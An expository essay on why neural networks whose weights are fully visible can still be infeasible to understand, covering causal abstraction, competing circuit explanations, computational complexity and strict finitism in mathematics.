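# Neural networks that are understandable in principle but not in practice

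## What does it mean to understand a network when every weight is visible?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, combines the results and passes on a new list. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every input. During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. The weights stay fixed after training. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a score for every token that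 might come next.

Anyone who has the file of weights can recompute each of these steps. In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of a trillion-parameter model online (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). "Parameter" is roughly another word for weight. Access to every weight doesn't by itself explain what a network is doing, though it may seem that anyone could then understand the network completely with enough effort. AI companies have always had this access to their own models, yet every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The main field devoted to that job is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform.

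People often call networks "understandable in principle". The phrase covers both an explanation that a laboratory could produce next month and one that would take more computation than the universe could perform.

### A network small enough to explain

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to take four whole numbers between 0 and 63, each represented as one token, and output the largest. The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models, but they have only one layer and one attention head. An attention head lets a network draw on some input tokens more than others. From the dimensions they give, each network has 8,320 weights. Printed out, the weights would fill a pamphlet, and a person could read them all without learning what the network is for.

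The explanation they found is much shorter than the pamphlet. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to into the output. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with their connections, that is said to produce some behaviour. Here, one circuit determines where the head attends and another does the copying.

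Researchers test such an account with interventions, in which they set an internal component to a chosen value and observe what changes. Part of the attention calculation in these networks depends on a number's position in the sequence, not its size. When Gross and colleagues set that part to zero, average accuracy across 151 networks barely changed, from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the order of the numbers hardly matters to the result. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes over a stated set of inputs and interventions. The set needs to be stated because zeroing one component and measuring average accuracy is only one of very many possible tests.

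Analysis of this sort can reveal things that outputs alone do not. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Eshuijs and colleagues on a model that judged film reviews. Its attention heads used an actor's name to steer the verdict before the model had fully processed the review. The weights determined this behaviour, but they make up a formula, which can be exact without being intelligible. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are "fully transparent" mathematically, but argues that we cannot, in general, interpret the formula to see how its parts contribute to the output. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and researchers often propose them after the fact.

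### Running every input

Someone who only wants to know what a network does, not how, might skip the explanation and run the network on every possible input. This works for the small networks, where four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 give 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues estimate that running them all takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, which a machine that does a trillion operations a second would finish in under two and a half minutes.

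They stopped at four numbers because longer sequences weren't feasible to treat this way. The work is proportional to v^(k+1) × k × d, where v is the size of the vocabulary, k the length of the input and d the width of the network. A fifth number multiplies the work by about 80, so the same machine would need about three hours for one network and nearly three weeks for all 151. With ten numbers, a single network would take more than 700,000 years.

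A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 inputs that are 1,000 tokens long. The observable universe has fewer than 10⁹⁰ atoms. If 10⁹⁰ computers each processed a trillion inputs a second for 10¹⁸ seconds, which is more than twice the age of the universe, they would get through 10¹²⁰ inputs, or one in every 10^4880.

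A claim about a network is local if it concerns one input or a given list of inputs, and global if it concerns every possible input. A team can settle many local claims about a language model by running it, but no one will ever settle a global claim that way. There may be other ways, since understanding the mechanism can reduce the number of runs needed. If order truly made no difference to the small networks, one run could cover up to 24 orderings of the same four numbers. Gross and colleagues used savings of this kind to build proofs.

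### Four meanings of "could be understood"

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls a system opaque in principle if no human, user or developer, may be in a position to understand it, and argues that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in this way. Against that, a commenter under *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on what makes a network interpretable, remarked that a person with enough time and scratch paper can simulate any algorithm at all. I​t is possible to accept both, because "could be understood" has at least four meanings:

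1. Some finite procedure would produce the explanation, with no limit on time, memory or energy. This is the logician's "in principle".
2. No law of nature forbids anyone from producing it.
3. An efficient algorithm would produce it, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately as networks get larger.
4. A particular laboratory could produce it now, with the machines, money and people it has or could get. This is feasibility, and it is always relative to somebody.

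The finite-procedure claim is true of almost anything one might want to know about a network's outputs on inputs of limited length, since one can imagine running every input, so it is not very informative. Running 10^5000 inputs is a finite procedure, but it is physically impossible. Strict finitists, who would admit into mathematics only numbers and proofs that could exist in practice, object to this sense of possibility altogether.

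Whether a method is feasible also doesn't depend only on whether computer scientists would class it as efficient. Running every input is extremely inefficient by their usual standard, but Gross and colleagues did it because their networks were tiny. A method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of weights would count as efficient, but for a trillion weights it needs 10³⁶ steps, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 30 billion years.

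### Finding, stating and checking

The difficulty of producing an explanation depends on how much computation it takes to find, how long it is, and how much computation it takes to confirm.

An example from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* shows that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. A university has 400 applicants for 100 dormitory places, and the dean has supplied a list of pairs who must not both get in. An acceptable choice is a list of only 100 names, and it is easy to check because 100 students form 4,950 pairs, each of which a clerk can look up on the dean's list. But there are around 10⁹⁶ ways to pick 100 students from 400, and when the dean's list is a difficult one, nobody knows a method of finding an acceptable choice that reliably avoids something like a search through those combinations.

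Now suppose the housing office announces that no acceptable choice exists. This claim is even shorter than the list of names, but no quick way to check it is known in general, because it covers all 10⁹⁶ choices. Global claims about networks are more like this announcement than like the list. For example, "The output is always the largest of the four numbers" is a short sentence, but confirming it takes 16,777,216 runs unless someone finds a better method.

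### P, NP and the growth of cost

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. It measures how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, which might be the number of students or of weights. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Trying every combination typically takes something like 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential. At n = 300, n³ is 27 million, while 2³⁰⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, as Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* notes.

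NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The dormitory problem is in NP. Every problem in P is too, since a computer can check an answer by solving the problem itself. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, as most experts believe, no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

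Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. A proof would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those that work in ways no one has thought of, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that there is no viable approach. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses solutions to the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, but none to P versus NP. An OpenAI model did refute a stronger hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (Aaronson, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026).

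Two features of these terms matter for networks. First, they are asymptotic, which means they describe how the required computation grows as n grows without limit, not how much is needed at any given size. Second, they usually concern the worst case. A method must work on all instances to count as solving a problem, so an NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, and a particular trained network might be one of them.

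### Humphreys on opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described the gap between access and understanding in computer simulations before the current wave of neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not know them all, given X's nature. Most simulations are opaque in this way to humans, because they have too many steps, and run too fast, for any person or group to go through them.

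Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who doubted that simulation raised new philosophical problems and had appealed to a future computer that calculates everything instantly. Humphreys called this "a philosophical fantasy". A weather model can't predict the weather if it finishes running after the weather has happened, whatever it could compute in principle.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definition to machine learning, interprets "could not know" as a practical impossibility due to the agent's limited time, money and computing power. Opacity in this sense is very close to infeasibility, and it can disappear. Humphreys accepts that this would happen if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation.

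The definition is weak because Humphreys leaves open what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". If the elements of a network are its weights and arithmetic steps, any computer that stores the file has them all, and it would be odd to say that the computer understands the network. If they are something like rules or concepts, a person could have every weight without knowing any of these elements. Humphreys quotes a similar example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would leave you with "a mountain of computer tape" and no way of recognising turbulence or temperature in it. Humphreys later raised a related concern about neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a 2017 paper in which Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado ask whether some of a network's internal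 representations might be permanently unknowable because they have no counterpart in familiar concepts.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) considers the original definition of opacity too narrow. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person trying to understand them. If that is right, a bigger budget or a cleverer reader would not always help.

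### Does a trained network have a short description?

Weinberg's water has a short description once someone has the concept of temperature. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask whether trained networks have one too. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. After training, however, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how it works.

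Lillicrap and Kording think a compact description is necessary for understanding, at least so far, and illustrate this with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games and no known short set of rules for perfect play, and any handful of rules a player learns leaves out a lot of information. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that object recognition is like Go, because the world is full of peculiarities. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and a famous song has a red one, but no principle generates these facts. They add that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. They also doubt that the temperature analogy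 carries over to brains, since gas atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique.

They present this as a conjecture backed by failed attempts. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they offer a good test for it, which is whether programmers could use it to write a powerful network directly, with no training. The number-picking networks of Gross and colleagues plausibly pass, since "attend to the larger number and copy it" is close to a recipe for setting the weights by hand. Some evidence also suggests that training can make networks simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network memorises its examples for a long time and then abruptly begins to generalise, usually while its internal complexity falls. This doesn't settle whether such a language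 can be found for networks that need knowledge of things in the world, such as balloons.

Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the training instead, because people do understand that part. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) also distinguishes a transparent training procedure from a trained network that no one can survey. But knowing the rule that updates the weights falls far short of knowing why it produces the network it does, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the learning process itself as opaque.

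Compactness is not sufficient for understanding either. The training code, data and random seed together fix the final weights, at least if the computation is exactly repeatable, and for some networks they may take up less space than the weights do. One commenter on the transparency post proposed that such a package makes a network understandable, and the reply was that it makes the *training* understandable. Another commenter noted that a short description may exist but be too hard to find. Kt complexity, one measure that reflects this, is the smallest value of length(p) + log(t) over all programs p that output the data, where t is p's running time. It penalises short programs that take a long time to run, but it does not include the time someone would spend searching for p, and for a network with a trillion weights the search may well take longer than running p.

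## What would a complete causal explanation of a network contain?

A causal explanation identifies what would have made things turn out differently. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from philosophers such as James Woodward and applies it to networks, where a researcher can change the input or any internal component and observe what follows. It is less clear when such an explanation would be complete. It might have to include every causal fact about the network, or it might be a simpler model that gives the same results as the network under every intervention. It might also be any body of knowledge that would let someone answer every question about how the network would behave if something changed.

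### The weights as the explanation

The weights and the list of arithmetic steps include every causal fact about a network, because anyone who has them can work out the effect of changing an activation. Geiger and colleagues grant that in this sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about it, but they don't count this as understanding the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, for a single input x, a trace of every intermediate number in the computation formally proves that the network turns x into the output y. They call this the "straightforward explanation", and every network has one. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the trace, so we need to know which parts it can omit while still being right about the causes.

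### Matching a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third. To test whether the network does the same, Geiger and colleagues write this procedure as a small causal model whose high-level variables are the inputs x, y and z, the intermediate sum S = x + y, and the output S + z.

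The next step is to locate each variable in the network. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a non-overlapping group of activations and a rule for computing the variable's value from that group. The explanation omits activations that belong to no group. Together, the rules form a map τ from network states to algorithm states.

An interchange intervention then tests the alignment. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations in the group that supposedly holds S. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that group with the saved activations. If the group holds x + y, the network should add 4 + 5 from the first input to 3 from the second, and output 12 instead of 6.

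However, an output of 12 isn't enough to show that the group holds x + y. If it held y + z, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, and if it held x + z, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. Taking the saved activations from (2, 4, 7) instead separates the hypotheses, because the predicted outputs are then 9 for x + y, 12 for y + z and 11 for x + z. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs to try. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair, and also for the million swaps of the activations that hold z, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

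In general, let L be the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The requirement is

τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart. In words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the number of swaps on which the two outputs agree divided by the number of swaps tried. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

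"Every intervention" now means only every interchange intervention. An activation could take any numerical value, but interchange interventions use only values that some input produces. This restriction is reasonable because the algorithm specifies the meaning of only those values. But a perfect score doesn't measure what happens when someone sets an activation to a value that no input would produce.

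Variables also need not be stored in separate neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) gives an example in which two neurons store two inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither neuron holds either input by itself, but rotating the axes back recovers both. The paper uses a method called distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation until swapping values along the rotated axes produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

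### What the test finds in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the adding test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it further until it could perfectly add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, then tested which sums it had formed at each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find x, y and z separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, x + y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But no pair fitted every swap, and the model seemed to hold different partial sums for different inputs.

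The hypothesis that the model had already formed the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. Swapping enough of the activations carries over the entire other input, so the output changes to match. A hypothesis with hardly any content can therefore get a perfect score. For this reason, Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a hypothesis as well as its accuracy. They let the hypothesized algorithm vary with the input and count the inputs to which the hypothesis assigns some internal structure. They find that accuracy falls as this number rises.

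Geiger and colleagues reported a partial match of this kind in 2021. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on a hard set of logic questions, and its activations partly followed the structure of a logical procedure for answering them. A weaker network that scored 46% showed no such structure. They presented this as a reply to Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compact explanations. The result shows that a large network can partly follow a readable procedure, though they chose a task for which people already had one.

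### n components, 2^n subsets

Ablating a component means removing its contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. A network with n components has 2^n subsets to ablate. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144, or about 2.2 × 10^43, subsets of heads to test on each prompt.

Checking a circuit that someone has already found runs into the same growth. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences where one person gives something to another, a task called indirect object identification. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in 7 classes, and one of their criteria for it is completeness. As Niels and Iván set out in a post on the forum LessWrong, a circuit C in a model M is complete if

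|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every subset K of the circuit, where F measures performance on the task and ∖K means "with K removed". A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 = 67,108,864 subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled them instead, by choosing subsets at random, by removing whole classes of heads, and by searching greedily for subsets that made the circuit look bad.

Exact answers are available when the subsets are small. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) finds that three heads suffice for the same task in GPT-2 small, given a threshold of 0.9 on its measure. No smaller set is enough, because among all 144 heads no single head scores above 0.073 and none of the 10,296 pairs scores above 0.466. At a threshold of 0.95, the smallest sufficient set has four heads, but only among sets drawn from a pool of 14 candidates. The 26 heads identified by Wang and colleagues serve a different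 purpose, which is to trace the behaviour from end to end.

### An answer to every question about change

A complete explanation could instead be one that lets someone answer any question of the form "what would the network do if this were different?" Nobody could list all the answers. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so asking what would happen if each possible subset of them were removed already gives 2^144 questions about a single prompt.

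So the answers have to come from a rule that generates them on request. The weights are such a rule, because a computer can use them to run the network with the change made and report the result. Unless the definition specifies who must answer, how quickly and with what aids, the weights alone satisfy it, and we understand the network no better than before.

A standard of completeness also has to specify which questions an explanation must answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on its intended use, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less from an explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour in a critical system. The standard is sensible once the questions, the precision and the person are fixed, but an explanation that meets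 it is complete only relative to those choices.

That leaves the simpler model as the most useful candidate, because it omits things and can fail a test. Its main difficulty is that many simpler models may pass the same test.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In a toy example from Niels and Iván, node A does a task perfectly. Of two other nodes, one always outputs −1 and the other +1, so their contributions cancel. The circuit containing all three nodes passes Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but so does A alone. The minimality test removes one node at a time, and removing only one of the cancelling nodes leaves the other's output uncancelled, so both appear necessary.

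Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically in trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

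Researchers searched in two ways for explanations of how a network with six hidden neurons computes XOR. They first started from the network, running every possible circuit with the rest deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They then started from the algorithm, taking two of 56 candidates and searching for groups of neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. The two searches produced 45,702 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

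Larger networks had more valid explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The counts are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits. A search of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

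How much this matters for language models is uncertain. XOR has only four cases, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer behaviour leaves fewer possible explanations. Running a circuit with everything else deleted shows that it can compute XOR by itself, but not that the whole network relies on it. If a network computes something twice, two circuits will pass this test and neither is a mistake. The matches under interchange interventions are harder to dismiss because the whole network was running during those tests.

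Méloux and colleagues suggest several ways forward. One is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Those who want a single explanation could use stricter tests, which would require it to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. A third option is to test each explanation against many criteria at once. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node.

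### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

The results of Méloux and colleagues concern explanations that happen to coexist in particular networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about the map between network and algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally restricts this map to rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

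Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, when tested with interchange interventions. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough suitably ordered neurons to match the algorithm's steps. The first condition holds for text, and they argue that the others are realistic. Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover it, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that lead to the required output.

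They then showed that a computer can learn such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and the model should predict "Juana" as the next word. The algorithm chooses the name based on the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters at 100% accuracy when the models' weights were still random. Such models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, non-linear maps exceeded 80% accuracy on small random networks.

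For one candidate algorithm for the simpler task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. Accuracy was also low when the sentences used to train the map had no names in common with those used to test it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. If there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly, they recommend allowing only linear maps. Otherwise, they suggest weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do this. They think success on new inputs should also count. Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress at the task more closely than non-linear maps did. This makes linear maps seem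 more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally.

It seems reasonable to treat the map between the algorithm and the network as part of the explanation and to count its length. If a three-line algorithm needs a large second network to connect it to the first, the full explanation is much longer than three lines. One way to account for this added length is to score explanations by the length of the proofs they support.

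### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful that there is a right answer. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis says that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define a network's "ur-explanation" as the ideal account of its behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A proposed explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so getting the outputs right is not enough.

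They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories weren't at least roughly true. Networks make accurate predictions about cases they weren't trained on, so they have probably captured something real. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations layer by layer, including when the researcher intervenes on the network, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

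This argument only works if wrong explanations rarely succeed. If the XOR network has a single ur-explanation, then nearly all of the 45,702 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are wrong, even though they passed the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that matching every layer is a stricter test than the ones applied to many of those explanations. They also acknowledge that current statistical tests may be much too weak. Even so, the argument better supports the claim that a network has real structure than the claim that only one account of it is correct.

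Even if an ur-explanation exists, people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are concerned that a network may use "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. They don't argue that the principle is true, but ask others to make it precise and prove or refute it. If even the weak form is false, they think that researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider working on something else.

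The principle makes a strong assumption about what people can understand, even given enough time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. It is modelled on the universality of computers, the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But that result places no limit on time or memory, and simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it. People do learn new concepts, which supports the principle. Networks trained on data about our world may also come to share more concepts with us as they grow, though nobody knows whether they will or how large they would have to be.

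The number of facts a network uses may be a greater danger than alien concepts. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about object recognition, every fact could be familiar and there would still be too many for a person to understand. The "explanatory complexity class" is also undefined, so a defender of the principle can claim that any network nobody understands falls outside it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and shouldn't depend on the number of inputs, and they accept that finding the explanation may take a lot of work. This limit still allows explanations that are too long for anyone to read. For a network with n = 10^12 parameters, an explanation of length n^0.5 would have a million symbols, about as many as a couple of long novels. A length of n^0.9 also grows more slowly than n, but it would be 63 billion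 symbols, which would take a person about 2,000 years to read at one symbol a second without sleeping.

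## What do strict finitists mean by a feasible number or proof?

Strict finitists, whose view many writers call ultrafinitism, accept only feasible numbers and proofs, meaning ones that somebody could produce in practice. Most mathematicians, by contrast, would say that any finite string of symbols exists, even an explanation 63 billion symbols long, whether or not anyone could write it out.

Strict finitism goes further than intuitionism, the better-known school that accepts a mathematical object only when someone has shown how to construct it. Intuitionists accept constructions that are possible only in principle. The logician Paul Bernays questioned this in 1935 with the example of 67^(257^729), which Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) quotes at its opening. The formula takes a few seconds to write, but the ordinary numeral would have about 10^1757 digits. Intuitionists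 hold that this numeral exists, and Bernays asked what that could mean, "since in practice we are not in a position to obtain it".

### Counting up to exhaustion

Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, a Soviet mathematician, poet and dissident, based a programme for rebuilding mathematics on this doubt. People count "0, 1, 2, 3 and so on", and he asked how far "and so on" goes. His answer, quoted in Sazonov's *On Feasible Numbers* (1995), was "Up to exhaustion!" According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026), the logician Harvey Friedman once pressed him to be more exact by going through the powers of 2, from the smallest towards 2^100, and asking whether each one was really a number. Yessenin-Volpin kept saying yes but took longer to answer each time, until the conversation became interminable.

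Sazonov treats decimal and binary numerals as abbreviations, so on his view one can doubt a number like 2^200 even though its decimal numeral has only 61 digits. To have the number itself, one must reach it by adding 1 over and over, or write it as a row of that many strokes. Since 2^200 is about 1.6 × 10^60, a machine that counted a billion billion times a second would need nearly four trillion trillion times the age of the universe to reach it.

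That puts 2^200 out of reach of any machine we know how to build, though perhaps not out of reach of physics. Brian Rotman, quoted in Arteche's *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity* (2021), put the energy of the visible universe at about 10^75 joules and estimated that an ideal computer could use it to count to about 10^96. Time isn't a decisive obstacle either, since counting to 2^200 would take less than three billion years if each count took only the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Sazonov's own example of an infeasible number is 2^1000, which is about 10^301 and exceeds the number of electrons in the universe. Counting to it would take far more energy and time than the universe could provide.

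Strict finitists require proofs to be feasible too. Sazonov thinks a genuine proof should be short enough to write in a book, and uses a variant of chess to show that proving something exists can be much easier than constructing it. Suppose each player makes two moves per turn, and the game ends after at most 100 moves. White then has a strategy that never loses. If White had none, Black could always force a win. But White could begin by moving a knight out and back, leaving Black to start from the original position, and then use Black's winning strategy. This proof fits in a paragraph but doesn't show what White's strategy is. An intuitionist can reply that trying every line of play would eventually find it, but a strict finitist won't accept a search that nobody could finish.

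### Wang's paradox

Write F(n) for "n is feasible". Strict finitists seem committed to three axioms:

- Zero axiom: F(0).
- Successor axiom: for every n, if F(n), then F(n + 1).
- Limit axiom: not F(2^200).

The successor axiom, that n + 1 is feasible whenever n is, is plausible because anyone who can count to n can surely count one further. Denying it would mean that some number is the last feasible one, and nobody believes they could find it. Yessenin-Volpin's view of feasible numbers resembles how we think about childhood, which ends even though no one can say on which day.

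Together the axioms are inconsistent. The zero axiom gives F(0), and applying the successor axiom 2^200 times gives F(2^200), which contradicts the limit axiom. Mathematicians would normally reach F(2^200) faster by induction, the rule that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. In 1975 the philosopher Michael Dummett named the puzzle Wang's paradox, after the logician Hao Wang, and concluded that strict finitism is incoherent. The puzzle is a form of the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too.

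Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, explain that strict finitism, which Dummett attacked, threatened his own case for intuitionism. Dummett held that we learn what mathematical statements mean by being trained to carry out constructions, so the meanings can't go beyond constructions we are capable of. If "capable" means capable in practice, this argument supports strict finitism instead, and it must be flawed if strict finitism is incoherent.

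One way out is to drop the successor axiom and accept a largest number. Gorbow and Linnebo think this would cripple mathematics. Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, ran into a similar difficulty when he tried to do without infinity. Quanta Magazine reports that several sets of axioms he tried were too weak to prove that a + b always equals b + a. But a largest number needn't be a disaster. Sazonov describes a version of arithmetic that stops at a number chosen to suit the problem, such as 8 for a chessboard, and notes that the theory of computation on such finite rows of numbers is essentially the theory of polynomial-time computation. Most strict finitists have preferred to keep the successor axiom and look for the fault elsewhere.

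### A contradiction nobody could write down

Parikh offered a way to do this four years before Dummett's paper. He added F to Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, but did not allow induction on statements that contain F. The obvious derivation of the contradiction then has to use the successor axiom 2^200 times, so it doesn't count as a proof if a proof must be something a person or machine could write down. Parikh called such theories almost consistent, since they contain a contradiction that nobody will ever derive.

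This reply is attractive because it applies the strict finitist's standard to proofs as well as numbers, but it wrongly assumes that the obvious proof for 2^200 is close to the shortest. Arteche credits the logician George Boolos with observing that a proof for a limit of ℓ needs only about log₂ ℓ steps, or about 200 for 2^200.

The shorter proof uses a series of lemmas, numbered by k:

Lemma k: for every n, if F(n), then F(n + 2^k).

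Lemma 0 is the successor axiom, because 2^0 = 1. To prove Lemma 1, we apply Lemma 0 twice. If F(n) holds, the first use gives F(n + 1), and the second gives F(n + 2). Each later lemma follows from the one before in the same way. If F(n) holds, Lemma k gives F(n + 2^k), and a second use gives F(n + 2^k + 2^k), which is F(n + 2^(k+1)). After 200 rounds we have Lemma 200, and setting n = 0 gives F(2^200).

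A round takes three or four lines, so the whole derivation of the contradiction would fill about 20 pages. It is this short because each lemma is proved for every n, so the next lemma can use it twice without proving it twice. If we replaced each use of a lemma with that lemma's proof, and kept going until only the axioms were left, the successor axiom would again appear 2^200 times.

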